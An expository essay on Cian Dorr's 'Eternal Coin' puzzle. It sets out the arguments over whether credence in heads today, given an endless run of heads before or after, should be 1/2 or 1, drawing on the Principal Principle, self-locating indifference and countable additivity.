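# Dorr's Eternal Coin: a puzzle about self-locating conditional credence

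## The coin, the question and the two candidate answers

The Eternal Coin is a thought experiment in the philosophy of probability. A fair coin is tossed once every day, in a world with no first day and no last. How confident should you be that it lands heads today, supposing that it has landed heads on every earlier day, or that it will land heads on every later day? The first answer that comes to mind is 1/2. Cian Dorr's *The Eternal Coin*, published in *Philosophical Perspectives* in December 2010, argues that the answer is 1.

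Two more stipulations complete the story. You are ideally rational, and the coin is causally cut off from you, so that you never see it land and never come across any evidence about how it has landed or will land. Days go by and you learn nothing about it. Three letters then do most of the work:

- H: the coin lands heads today.
- P: the coin has landed heads on every past day.
- F: the coin will land heads on every future day.

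Letters side by side stand for "and", so HF is heads today and on every future day. A credence is a degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1, and Cr(A|B) is your credence in A on the supposition that B. All the credences here also suppose that the coin is as the story describes it. What, then, are Cr(H|P) and Cr(H|F)? Dorr thinks only two answers worth considering:

- HALF: both of these credences are 1/2.

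- ONE: both of them are 1.

H, P and F are centred propositions, which means that their truth depends on who or when you are as well as on what the world is like. "The coin lands heads today" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, whereas the truth of "The coin lands heads on 1 May 2040" doesn't change from day to day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* describes beliefs of the first kind as concerning your position in the world, as opposed to how the world is in itself. Someone who knew the coin's result on every date could still be unsure about H if she had lost track of the date.

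### Supposing something that has probability 0

The textbook way to find a conditional credence is to divide: Cr(A|B) = Cr(A and B) / Cr(B). With an ordinary die, your credence in a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

This ratio formula breaks down for the coin. The chance of heads on all of the last n days is 1/2^n, which is about one in a thousand for ten days and about one in 10^30 for a hundred. P entails each of these finite runs, so it cannot be more probable than any of them, and its probability must be 0. The same goes for F, HP and HF, so dividing gives 0/0. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, puts the difficulty in terms of multiplication. Everyone agrees that Cr(H and P) should equal Cr(H|P) times Cr(P), but here that equation becomes 0 = Cr(H|P) × 0. Any number satisfies it, so your unconditional credences don't determine whether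 HALF or ONE is correct.

P is a null proposition, one that is possible but has probability 0, and so is every other complete record of the coin's past. The question therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that P cannot happen. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, points out that if probability 0 made a sequence of tosses impossible, every infinite sequence would be impossible, yet the coin has to land in some sequence. He also gives cases in which a credence conditional on a null proposition seems to have a definite value. The probability that a coin lands heads forever, given that it lands heads forever, is surely 1. If an infinitely fine dart is thrown at the line from 0 to 1, with no bias towards any part of it, the probability that it hits 1/4, given that it hits either 1/4 or 3/4, is surely 1/2. The ratio formula gives no value in either case, because it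 would require dividing by 0.

Hájek's remedy is to take conditional probability as basic and derive unconditional probability from it, reversing the usual order. The ratio formula still holds as a constraint whenever the denominator is positive. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, describes the formula as the basic mathematical fact about conditional probability, though one that philosophers need not treat as a definition. Dorr follows Hájek, while Myrvold would rather leave credences like Cr(H|P) undefined.

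Basic conditional credences still have to obey rules. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives two that the theories of Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi share. First, any possible proposition has credence 1 given itself. Second, Cr(A and B|C) equals Cr(A|B and C) times Cr(B|C), which is the multiplication rule conditional on C. An unconditional credence is then a credence conditional on the whole range of possibilities. Neither rule is about coins or days, so the choice between HALF and ONE has to rest on something else.

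A more contentious rule, countable additivity, requires the probability of an infinite list of exclusive alternatives to be the sum of their separate probabilities. For example, the coin's first tails after today might come tomorrow (probability 1/2), the day after (1/4), the day after that (1/8) and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, leaving probability 0 for F. But a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number would violate the rule. If probabilities are real numbers, each ticket has probability 0 and the zeros sum to 0, yet some ticket is certain to win. Anyone who thinks such a lottery is possible can accept only finite additivity, which applies the same rule to finite lists. Thong requires only finite additivity of a rational credence function. Dorr grants that anyone who accepts ONE has to give up countable additivity.

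### The case for HALF

The coin in the story is fair, and the tosses of a fair coin are independent. So whatever results you suppose for the other days, as long as they are consistent with each other, the chance of heads today stays at 1/2. This applies to P and F too. The argument still needs a step from the coin's chances to your credences.

David Lewis introduced the Principal Principle in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) to capture how beliefs about chance ought to guide other beliefs. Let C be a reasonable credence function to have before any evidence comes in. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and let E be any further information that is compatible with X and admissible at t. According to the principle, C(A|X and E) = x. Roughly, information is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on the chance of A.

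Lewis's examples are close to the puzzle. Suppose you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of heads at noon, although its centre of mass is off, it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and thousands of tosses of duplicate coins have come out about 90% heads. Lewis answers that you should still be 50% confident of heads at noon. The lopsided record is a reason to doubt that the coin is fair, but it can affect your expectations only by raising that doubt. If a fairly reliable witness tells you after noon that the coin landed heads, however, your credence should go most of the way to 1. The report is inadmissible because it bears directly on the outcome.

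P looks like the limiting case of the 86 heads, a lopsided record for a coin whose chance of heads the story fixes. F is slightly different because it concerns future tosses, and one might wonder whether evidence about the future is admissible. Dorr's version of the argument does not depend on the answer. The conditional chance of heads today given F is 1/2, and your credences should match the chances the story fixes, so Cr(H|F) is also 1/2.

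Part of the appeal of ONE may come from a confusion, which Dorr clears up. If you learnt that a coin had landed heads on every past day, you should expect heads today with far more than 50% confidence, because you should stop believing that the coin is fair. If you begin with one chance in a million that the coin has two heads and are otherwise sure that it is fair, twenty heads in a row make the two hypotheses about equally likely, and your credence in heads on the next toss rises to about three in four. After forty heads, the odds against fairness are more than a million to one. As Myrvold notes, an endless run of heads reduces your credence in a fair coin with independent tosses to 0, provided you gave the alternatives some credence to begin with.

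None of this supports ONE. Both answers concern your credence in H on the supposition that P is true *and* the coin is fair, and you can't doubt a supposition the way you can doubt a belief. If you answer 1 because all those heads suggest that the coin is biased, you are ignoring the supposition that it is fair. An argument for ONE has to assume throughout that the coin is fair, as Dorr's arguments do.

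The step from chance to credence is less secure than it looks, though, because Lewis formulated his principle for propositions about what the world is like. He remarked that a fully general treatment would need something like centred worlds, to cover people who are unsure who or when they are, and then set the matter aside. Wilhelm, in *Centering the Principal Principle*, observes that philosophers have often applied the principle to centred propositions. The case for HALF does the same, since H is about *today*. In later work, Dorr, Hawthorne and Isaacs cite the 2010 paper for this sort of difficulty with indexical words and principles about chance.

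### The same run of heads, begun a day earlier

Dorr offers three arguments for ONE. Two are hard to dismiss and come later. The first of these appeals to indifference about the date, and the second compares today's credences with tomorrow's. The remaining argument is short, and Dorr does not accept it.

F is an endless run of heads that begins tomorrow, and HF is one that begins today. They are events of the same qualitative type that differ only in their starting day, and in a world without a first or last day, neither starting day is special. So you should regard them as equally likely. But HF is F with one more head in front. If your credence in that extra head, given F, were less than 1, you would be treating HF as less likely than F. Therefore Cr(H|F) = 1. A parallel argument about P and HP, which are runs of heads with no beginning that end yesterday and today respectively, gives Cr(H|P)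 = 1.

An argument that Timothy Williamson published in 2007 inspired the puzzle. Suppose a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times, starting with a first toss. "Heads on every toss" and "heads on every toss from the second on" are events of the same type, so they have the same probability. But the first is half as probable as the second, because it requires one more head. Both probabilities must therefore be 0, the only number equal to half of itself.

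Williamson argued against the idea, which Lewis and others held, that a rational person gives probability 0 only to what is impossible. On that view an endless run of heads gets an infinitesimal probability, a positive number smaller than every ordinary fraction. Infinitesimals do not help against Williamson, since half of an infinitesimal is a different, smaller infinitesimal. Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that the two events differ in a way that could account for different probabilities, because one event includes the other and occupies a stretch of time that includes the other's. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, defends Williamson against Colin Howson's objection that the two events are not of the same type. Howson (2019) renewed his criticism in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, subtitled "refuted prior to publication".

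The Eternal Coin suits this kind of reasoning better than Williamson's own example in one respect. His sequence has a first toss, so the run that starts with the second toss has a toss before it and the full run has none. Someone could claim that this difference matters. Dorr's coin has no first toss, so every run that starts on some day has infinitely many tosses before it.

Even so, the argument for ONE borrows from Williamson's argument, but his conclusion does not support it. Both arguments use the fact that the probability of HF is Cr(H|F) times the probability of F, and both hold that HF and F are equally probable. Williamson keeps Cr(H|F) at 1/2 and infers that both probabilities must be 0. The equation then holds whatever the value of Cr(H|F), so it gives no reason to raise that value to 1.

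Dorr distinguishes two senses in which you can regard a pair of hypotheses as equally likely. They are equally likely in the weak sense if you give them the same unconditional credence, and in the strong sense if you give them the same credence conditional on their disjunction, the proposition that at least one of them is true. Null propositions can be equally likely in the weak sense but not the strong. For example, "the dart hits 1/4" and "the dart hits 1/4 or 3/4" both have probability 0, but conditional on at least one of them being true, the first has credence 1/2 and the second has credence 1.

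F and HF both have credence 0, so they are equally likely in the weak sense, which is compatible with HALF. The argument for ONE needs them to be equally likely in the strong sense, which compares their credences conditional on "F or HF". Since HF entails F, "F or HF" is equivalent to F. Conditional on F, F has credence 1 and HF has credence Cr(H|F). Calling them equally likely in the strong sense therefore already assumes that Cr(H|F) = 1, and a defender of HALF will want a reason to accept that.

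The two runs are qualitatively the same considered on their own, but they relate differently to the disjunction: F is equivalent to it, while HF is only one way for it to be true. Treating them differently on that supposition therefore breaks no symmetry in the story. Weintraub's reply also depends on one event including the other, but Dorr's claim is more modest because he lets inclusion affect only conditional credences and leaves the unconditional ones equal.

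Thong argues that the strong sense is too coarse a measure of equal confidence in some cases. Given that the dart lands either in the stretch of its line from 0.1 up to but not including 0.2, or in the stretch from 0.8 to 0.9 including both end points, each stretch has credence 1/2. But if you should be more confident of any possible event than of an impossible one, as several philosophers hold, then on natural assumptions you should be very slightly more confident of the second stretch, because it has one more point. A finer measure would not rescue the argument for ONE, because it would give HF no better claim to equality with F. On the principle behind Thong's example, you should be more confident of F than of HF, since F is true in every case where HF is true and in some others too.

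The distinction between the two senses depends on taking conditional credence as basic. Someone who accepts HALF and derives conditional credence from infinitesimal credences, as Lewis did, must give HF exactly half the infinitesimal credence they give F. Two runs of the same type then differ in unconditional credence only because one starts a day earlier, and Williamson objected to this. Dorr suggests in a footnote that this may be a good reason to reject the reduction to infinitesimals.

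## Indifference about the date against the coin's known chance

Suppose F is true, so the coin lands heads every day from tomorrow on. Unless it has always landed heads, this endless run has a first day, and you have no idea whether that day is tomorrow or was a thousand years ago. In his argument from self-locating indifference, Dorr uses this ignorance about the date to derive a credence about today's toss.

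The principle behind the argument is easiest to see in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result, and if it is tails they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Thirders say that when she wakes, her credence that the coin landed heads should be 1/3, while halfers say it should be 1/2. In Dorr's variant, you suspect that someone will give you a drug on Monday night that erases all your memories of Monday. You wake up, and the last thing you remember is Sunday. Given that you get the drug, you should be equally confident that it is Monday and that it is Tuesday. Halfers and thirders disagree about how confident you should be that you get the drug, but both accept this conditional split, so an argument that relies only on the split is compatible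 with both views.

Dorr states the general principle for two centred propositions, A and B, that cannot both be true. They must agree about who you are and what the world is like as a whole, and differ only about when it is. If either is ever true of you, each must be true of you for the same length of time, such as a day. Considered before any evidence, A and B must also make it equally likely that you would have the evidence you do. When these conditions hold, you should give A and B credence 1/2 each, conditional on "A or B". This is equality in the strong sense, so it has content even when A and B are null. Elga defended a similar principle in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). His principle extends to uncertainty about who you are, but covers only predicaments that feel exactly alike and belong to a single instant in a single possible world.

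### The last tails and the days after it

The argument divides F according to today's place in the run:

- K0: today is the last tails day before an endless run of heads.
- Ki, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on: today is the ith day of that run.
- K∞: the coin lands heads on every day, past, present and future.

F is true exactly when one of these is. Setting K∞ aside for now, the propositions differ only about when it is, because a history of the coin that contains a K0 day also contains one K1 day, one K2 day and so on. You never get evidence about how the coin lands, so nothing favours one of them over another. The principle also requires you to be alive on all of these days, so your life has to be as endless as the run. Any two of them are therefore equally likely in the strong sense.

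It follows that, given that one of K0 to Kn is true, your credence in each is 1/(n+1). Dorr's text has 1/n, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Adding more alternatives to the supposition cannot increase your credence in K0. So given only that one of K0, K1, K2 and so on is true, with no upper limit, your credence in K0 is at most 1/(n+1) for every n. If credences are real numbers, it must therefore be 0. All the other Ki entail that today's toss is heads, and so does K∞, so Cr(H|F) = 1. A parallel argument, which counts back from the end of a run with no beginning, gives Cr(H|P) = 1. Readers who prefer infinitesimal credences can take "1" to mean "infinitely close to 1".

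HALF is incompatible with treating the days equally. Given F, today's toss is tails only if K0 is true, so HALF gives K0 a credence of 1/2 and leaves 1/2 for all the other days together. If you extend HALF to earlier tosses in the natural way, K1 gets 1/4, K2 gets 1/8 and so on. You would then be more than 99.9% confident that the last tails came today or in the past nine days, even though the run of heads goes on forever and nothing in your evidence suggests that it began recently.

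A defender of HALF can explain these numbers by the results each hypothesis requires. K9 requires heads today and on the eight days before, and tails the day before that, which makes ten results with a chance of 1/2 each. K0 requires only a single tails. But if you consider the coin's whole history, K9 does not require a more unusual history than K0 does, because every history with a K0 day also has a K9 day. The dispute is over which of these comparisons should guide your credence about today.

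### Three tosses and an unknown day

A small finite example, which is not in Dorr's paper, shows where the conflict begins. Someone tosses a fair coin on three successive days, and you don't know which of the three days it is. With eight possible sequences and three possible days, there are 24 equally likely cases. All later tosses land heads in 14 of them. (On the third day there are no later tosses, so this is trivially true.)

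| Sequence | Cases in which all later tosses are heads | Of these, heads today |
|---|---|---|
| The four that end in tails | 4 | 0 |
| Heads-tails-heads and tails-tails-heads | 4 | 2 |
| Tails-heads-heads | 3 | 2 |
| Heads-heads-heads | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 7 |

Today's toss is heads in 7 of the 14 cases, so indifference about the day gives heads a probability of 1/2, which matches the coin's chance. The two would still match if there were a million tosses.

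Now suppose you learn that the sequence is tails-heads-heads. All later tosses are heads whichever day it is, and two of the three days are heads days, so your credence in heads today should be 2/3. In general, if the sequence ends with a tails followed by L heads, then L + 1 days have only heads after them, and L of those are heads days. Your credence should then be L/(L+1), which is 10/11 for a run of ten and tends to 1 as the run gets longer. This is not an objection to the Principal Principle, because you know how the coin landed.

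Before you learn the sequence, sequences with short final runs of heads keep the figure at 1/2. Of the seven cases in which today's toss is tails, four come from sequences with no final run of heads and two from sequences whose final run is a single toss. The Eternal Coin has no last toss, so F (heads on every later day) requires an endless run of heads. F therefore rules out all histories with short final runs, and every remaining history is like the L/(L+1) case with an infinite L.

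A defender of HALF can correctly reply that before you learn the sequence, the figure is exactly 1/2 however many tosses there are, so it shows no trend towards 1. The figure does approach 1 as you lengthen a run that you know about, and the finite cases don't settle whether lengthening that run or lengthening the whole sequence is the better guide to an endless coin.

### The price in countable additivity

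The argument for ONE assigns credence 0 to each of K0, K1, K2 and so on, conditional on one of them being true. Zeros don't add up to 1, so countable additivity fails for these conditional credences. The days of the run are like the tickets in the infinite fair lottery, which Bruno de Finetti used as an example against countable additivity. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) quotes his complaint that countable additivity forces us to put practically all the probability on some finite set of tickets, perhaps an arbitrary one. HALF's series of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 puts nearly all of your credence on a few days, although HALF's defenders can say that the coin's chances determine which days those are.

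The standard objection to violating the rule is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair but together guarantee a loss. If you have credence 0 that ticket 1 wins, you should think it fair to promise someone a dollar if it wins and ask for nothing in return. The same goes for every other ticket. But some ticket will win, so you are certain to lose a dollar. Bartha's solution is to treat any two tickets as equally likely without giving any single ticket a probability. Applied to the coin, this would keep the equality between any two days of the run but leave K0 with no credence given the whole infinite list, so the argument would not establish ONE. It wouldn't help HALF either, because HALF is inconsistent with the equality.

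Giving up countable additivity is a less serious drawback than it seems, because the case for HALF also leads to giving it up. In *Solving a Paradox of Evidential Equivalence*, Dorr, Hawthorne and Isaacs consider infinitely many fair coins, exactly one of which lands heads. If your credences on that supposition were countably additive, you would have to be more than 99% confident, for some finite n, that the coin that landed heads was among the first n, which they find bizarre. The same is true of a single coin that lands heads exactly once in an endless history, because if its tosses are fair and independent, no day is more likely than any other to be the day it lands heads.

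### Repairing the Principal Principle

If the two principles conflict, indifference may be the one to give up. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles usually rest on confusing uncertainty with risk. Having no idea what day it is differs from knowing that the days have equal chances. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) mention a weaker principle that requires indifference only between positions at the same time. This principle would not support the argument for ONE, because that argument compares different days.

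Rejecting indifference can still make your credence differ from the known chance. In an example from Dogramaci and colleagues, an undeceived person lives on Monday, and a fair coin tossed that night determines whether Tuesday's only inhabitant is deceived (heads) or undeceived (tails). If you give less credence to being the deceived person than to each of the other three positions, and treat those three alike, your credence in heads falls below 1/2. Dogramaci and colleagues can avoid this result by reserving some credence for the possibility that you never exist. They set infinite cases aside, so the example does not refute HALF.

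Dorr puts little weight on indifference principles, which he thinks have "a well-deserved bad name". The Principal Principle, or something very like it, is central to reasoning about chance throughout the sciences, and he concedes that siding with it is legitimate when it directly conflicts with indifference. He therefore also offers an argument for ONE that does not rely on indifference. But anyone who accepts ONE still has to explain where the argument for HALF goes wrong.

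Dorr tentatively suggests that the Principal Principle doesn't apply when you think of a day as "today". He borrows an example from John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. Suppose we stipulate that "Lucky" names whoever will win a certain fair lottery. You can be very confident that Lucky will win while knowing that Lucky's chance of winning is as low as everyone else's, because thinking of this person as "Lucky" gives you information that the chances don't reflect. Similarly, you might know that the chance of heads today, given F, is 1/2 and still have credence 1 in heads today, given F.

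Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, gives an example where an ordinary indexical raises the same problem. A coin toss decides which of two twins sits in which of two dark sheds, and amnesia leaves each twin unsure who he is and which shed he is in. Each is certain that he is in *this* shed, although the chance that that twin would be in that shed was 1/2.

These examples allow for ONE but give no reason to believe it. The stipulation guarantees that Lucky wins, and a speaker is always in "this shed". But the meaning of "today" doesn't guarantee heads, so the reason for departing from 1/2 has to come from the arguments for ONE.

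The repair also raises the question of which ways of thinking about a day are suitable. Dorr notes that nearly all our thoughts about particular objects and times seem to involve something like self-location. If the Principal Principle applies to none of them, it is hard to see the point of giving chances to propositions about particular things. He therefore considers the view that basic chances attach only to purely qualitative propositions, which describe the overall pattern of events without identifying any particular object or time, such as "Some tails comes before an endless run of heads." The puzzle poses no obvious problem for the Principal Principle if it applies only to these propositions. Your credences about today would then depend on your qualitative credences and on whatever rules govern self-location, which may include indifference.

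Nearly all the chances that matter in science and daily life concern what happens to a particular thing in a particular period, such as the chance that this atom will decay in the next hour. So a defender of the proposal has to reconstruct these chances from qualitative ones, and then explain why they guide our expectations so well in ordinary cases. Dorr admits that both tasks are formidable.

Thomas partly addresses the second. A principle that applied only when your evidence was purely qualitative would hardly ever apply, because you nearly always know something about who and where you are. Thomas's version allows evidence about who and where you are, as long as that evidence picks out exactly one person and time in each possible world that the rest of your evidence leaves open. A "time" can be a whole day. The propositions whose chances you defer to must still be free of names and indexicals.

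Thomas does not discuss the Eternal Coin, but this principle bears on it. F does not locate you, because it is true on infinitely many days in any history in which it is ever true, so the principle does not yield HALF. K1 and K2 do locate you, given that there is an endless final run with a tails before it, and Thomas proves that any two propositions of this kind should be given equal credence.

The proof relies on an unrelated matter of chance, such as the toss of a second fair coin. Suppose you learn that either the second coin landed heads and K1 is true, or it landed tails and K2 is true. Exactly one day in each possible world fits what you learned, so your credence that the second coin landed heads should be 1/2, which makes "heads and K1" and "tails and K2" equally likely. Heads and tails are also equally likely given K1, and equally likely given K2, so K1 and K2 must be equally likely.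 Elga's argument for indifference uses an extra coin in much the same way. If this reasoning is right, the equal treatment of days in the argument for ONE follows from the link between chance and credence, and Weatherson's complaint about confusing uncertainty with risk is much weaker.

Wilhelm repairs the Principal Principle by giving centred propositions chances of their own, which can differ from person to person. Heads today could then have a chance of 1 for you, given F, while heads on that particular calendar date keeps its ordinary chance of 1/2. But one of Wilhelm's two methods for finding such chances requires working out the rational credences first, so we can't use that method to choose between HALF and ONE.

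### Infinitely many coins, finitely many heads

If the trouble comes from thinking of a toss as *today's*, it should disappear when you can pick out the toss qualitatively. Builes's *A Paradox of Evidential Equivalence* (2020) presents a case that tests this. You and infinitely many other people each toss a fair coin without looking, and you learn that only finitely many coins landed heads. How confident should you be that yours was one of them?

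Builes gives several arguments for 0. One is that if you learned that exactly n coins had landed heads, any positive credence that yours did would be higher than the credence you should have in some large finite group with the same number of heads. So your credence should be 0 whatever n is, and it seems enough to learn that n is finite. But if you learned only that finitely many of the *other* coins landed heads, your credence should stay at 1/2, because that has nothing to do with your coin. Yet learning this is equivalent to learning that finitely many of all the coins landed heads, because one more coin can't turn a finite number of heads into an infinite number. Builes thinks that every solution has serious drawbacks.

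To keep self-location out of the problem, Builes stipulates that you are the only person wearing a red shirt. In their 2021 reply, Dorr and colleagues make your coin a nickel and all the others quarters. They argue that your credence that the nickel lands heads, given that finitely many quarters land heads, should be 1/2 if it has any value at all. In one argument, the heads side of each quarter is painted green and the tails side blue, and the colours are reversed on the nickel. Nothing about fair coins favours landing heads over landing green, so this credence should equal your credence that the nickel lands green, given that finitely many quarters land green. But finitely many quarters land green exactly when finitely many land heads, and the nickel lands green exactly when it lands tails. Heads and tails are therefore equally likely for the nickel, given that finitely many quarters land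 heads.

The argument for 0 assumes that if your credence would be 0 whatever the answer to some question, it should be 0 already. This is an instance of a principle called conglomerability. The argument applies it to the question of how many coins landed heads. But if you ask how many *quarters* landed heads, your credence about the nickel is 1/2 whatever the answer, so the same principle supports 1/2. Dorr and colleagues conclude that conglomerability can't be used to decide between 0 and 1/2.

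The Eternal Coin has a similar structure. Given F and the coin's complete history, indifference about the date makes your credence in heads today 1, because at most one of the infinitely many candidate days is a tails day. Given F and today's date, the chance of heads on that date suggests a credence of 1/2. Averaging over the sequences and averaging over the days must give the same result in the three-toss example, but the results can differ when there are infinitely many days.

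If you have no qualitative way to pick out your own coin, self-locating indifference gives 0, since the proportion of coins that landed heads is 0. Dorr and colleagues accept that this conflicts with an unrestricted Principal Principle for conditional chances, as indifference already did in the Eternal Coin. They think defenders of indifference should keep the principle for qualitative propositions whose truth does not change over time, which is enough to give 1/2 for the nickel.

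Even a qualitative description doesn't guarantee a credence of 1/2. Suppose all the coins start as quarters, and after the tosses a demon chooses one at random and turns it into a nickel. If only finitely many coins landed heads, the demon has chance 0 of picking one of them, so your credence that the nickel landed heads should be 0. If the demon chooses before the tosses, your credence should be 1/2 again. Dorr and colleagues suggest that the self-locating case may be more like the version where the demon chooses after the tosses, since people often explain indifference as treating yourself as a random sample. ONE likewise treats today as a day drawn at random from a history in which every toss has already landed.

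## The argument from credences held today and tomorrow

Dorr's main argument for ONE, which doesn't assume indifference, compares your opinions about the coin today with your opinions tomorrow. You learn nothing about the coin in between, so you have no reason to change your mind. But an opinion about *today* can stay unchanged in two ways, and the argument requires both. You can keep the same opinion about a particular day, which you call "today" now and will call "yesterday" tomorrow, or you can keep the same opinion about "today", whichever day that is.

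Write ∨ for "or", Cr for your credences today and Cr+ for your credences tomorrow. The premises are:

- UPDATING: Cr+(HF | P ∨ HF) = Cr(F | HP ∨ F), and Cr+(P | P ∨ HF) = Cr(HP | HP ∨ F).
- CONSTANCY: Cr+(HF | P ∨ HF) = Cr(HF | P ∨ HF), and Cr+(P | P ∨ HF) = Cr(P | P ∨ HF).
- POSITIVITY: Cr(P | P ∨ F) > 0, and Cr(F | P ∨ F) > 0.

Suppose today is Monday. You would call a run of heads on every day from Tuesday onward F today and HF tomorrow. You would call a run of heads on every day up to and including Monday HP today and P tomorrow. UPDATING requires your credences about these two runs to stay the same while your descriptions of them change. Similarly, if you are 90% confident on Monday that it is raining, and you neither gain nor lose evidence about Monday's weather, you should be 90% confident on Tuesday that it rained yesterday.

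According to CONSTANCY, if the description HF looks half as likely as the description P today, the same description should look half as likely as P tomorrow. Opinions about rain don't usually stay constant like this because your evidence changes. You see rain on Monday and remember it on Tuesday. In the coin case, you have nothing to see or remember.

POSITIVITY rules out regarding either P or F as infinitely more likely than the other. Dorr compares the coin to an infinite row of houses running east to west, with one coin toss in each. It would be crazy to think that heads in every house to your east is infinitely more likely than heads in every house to your west. Time, unlike the row of houses, has a direction, but nothing in the story connects that direction with how the coin lands.

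### From the premises to ONE

The derivation also needs the multiplication rule and the fact that no credence exceeds 1. Let X be P ∨ HF, Y be HP ∨ F, and Z be P ∨ F. Y is X moved forward by a day, and both X and Y entail Z.

1. UPDATING and CONSTANCY together give Cr(HF|X) = Cr(F|Y) and Cr(P|X) = Cr(HP|Y).
2. By the multiplication rule, Cr(HF|Z) = Cr(H|F) × Cr(F|Z). POSITIVITY allows us to divide by Cr(F|Z), so Cr(H|F) = Cr(HF|Z) / Cr(F|Z).
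3. The same rule gives Cr(HF|Z) = Cr(HF|X) × Cr(X|Z) and Cr(F|Z) = Cr(F|Y) × Cr(Y|Z).
4. By line 1, Cr(HF|X) and Cr(F|Y) are equal, so they cancel, leaving Cr(H|F) = Cr(X|Z) / Cr(Y|Z).
5. The same steps for P give Cr(H|P) = Cr(HP|Z) / Cr(P|Z) = Cr(Y|Z) / Cr(X|Z).
6. Therefore Cr(H|F) = 1 / Cr(H|P).

If either of these credences were less than 1, the other would have to be more than 1. So both are 1.

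A numerical example shows the problem with HALF. Suppose you accept HALF and think P and F equally likely, given that one of them is true. HF is half as likely as F, so the odds of HF to P are 1 to 2. HP is half as likely as P, so the odds of F to HP are 2 to 1. CONSTANCY requires the odds of HF to P to be 1 to 2 again tomorrow, but UPDATING requires them to be 2 to 1. If P and F are not equally likely, both figures change, but UPDATING's is still four times CONSTANCY's.

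Myrvold gives a more general proof that replaces UPDATING and CONSTANCY with a single requirement, shift invariance. It requires conditional probabilities to stay the same when every proposition involved moves by the same number of days. He doesn't accept ONE, but he agrees that breaking this requirement looks "bizarre" if the endless sequence of tosses is real and not an idealisation of a long finite one. If you broke the requirement, your credence about the coin's past, described in exactly the same words, would differ on two successive days although you had learnt nothing.

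### An infinite bias towards the past or the future

Multiplying a ratio by four does not change it if it is zero or infinite. A defender of HALF can therefore keep UPDATING and CONSTANCY by rejecting POSITIVITY and treating one of P and F as infinitely more likely than the other.

Dorr points out that the defender has to say that rationality forbids every finite ratio between P and F, not just that it permits this bias. If rationality also permitted a finite ratio, someone who had one could rationally accept ONE, and HALF would not be the only rational answer. If rationality requires a bias towards one of the two in particular, the defender has to explain which one and why. If it permits either bias, it is strange that it should forbid all the milder attitudes in between.

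Dorr also argues that HALF would fail even with the bias. Suppose P is infinitely more likely than F. There is plausibly some proposition Q, about chancy matters unrelated to the coin, that is just improbable enough for "P and Q" to be only finitely more or less likely than F. Running the argument with "P and Q" in place of P then shows that Cr(H|F) = 1. To show that Cr(H|P) = 1, Dorr keeps P and replaces F with "F or Q", choosing a Q that makes the disjunction comparable with P.

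In the first of these substitutions, Q would have to be a null proposition, because multiplying by any positive probability would leave "P and Q" infinitely more likely than F. Q would also have to be improbable to the right degree. Dorr gives no example, and a defender of HALF could doubt that a suitable Q exists. But even if none does, the defender still needs a reason to prefer the past or the future, and it is hard to see what that reason could be.

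### Opinions that drift without evidence

Rejecting CONSTANCY means letting your view of "today" change as the days pass. HALF and UPDATING together fix the rate of change. If the ratio of your credence in HF to your credence in P is x today, it must be 4x tomorrow and 4^j times x in j days. If the two are equally likely today, HF will be about a million times as likely as P in ten days, and P was about a million times as likely as HF ten days ago. Over an endless life, the ratio would be at least 1/2 and less than 2 on exactly one day, and nothing in the story makes any day a better candidate than the others.

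To know what today's ratio should be, you would have to remember an earlier ratio and multiply it. This treats your past opinions as evidence about the coin, although you never based them on any information about how it landed. Dorr shows how odd this is with a case of temporary amnesia. Every morning you wake up knowing the general story but remembering nothing in particular about your past, and at noon your memories return. Your morning ratios will not differ systematically from day to day. Suppose this morning's ratio was 1 to 1, and at noon you remember that yesterday afternoon's was 8 to 1. Dorr doubts that you must now move to 32 to 1 to be consistent with yesterday's ratio. You now remember what you used to think, but this morning you had no reason to expect your earlier opinions to be any guide to the coin.

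On his view, rational people stay consistent over time by applying the same method to whatever evidence they have each day, without needing to consult their past credences. If the relevant evidence is the same, so is the result, as CONSTANCY requires.

### A predicted mistake about 11 October

The remaining option is to reject UPDATING. You then have the same view of "today" every day, but your view of any particular day changes as it gets closer and then falls further into the past. Suppose that HF and P are always equally likely, given that one of them is true, and that you extend HALF to the tosses on other days.

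Two hypotheses concern 11 October. The backward-looking one is that the coin lands heads on every day before it, and the forward-looking one is that the coin lands heads on that day and every day after it. On 1 October, the backward-looking hypothesis requires ten more heads than P, so it is 1/2^10 as likely as P. The forward-looking one requires ten fewer heads than HF, so it is 2^10 times as likely as HF. The odds of the backward-looking hypothesis to the forward-looking one are therefore 2^-10 to 2^10, or about one to a million, and you are almost certain that if either is true, it is the forward-looking one. On 21 October, the backward-looking hypothesis requires ten fewer heads than P and the forward-looking one requires ten more than HF, so you are almost certain that if either is true, it is the backward-looking one.

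You can work all this out in advance. Dorr imagines what you could say on 1 October. If 11 October has either feature, you will almost certainly be wrong on 21 October about which one it has. You won't have become irrational by then, forgotten any of your present evidence or lost track of the time. You will be using the same method you use now, which you trust today but expect to mislead you later. Dorr thinks no rational person could accept this.

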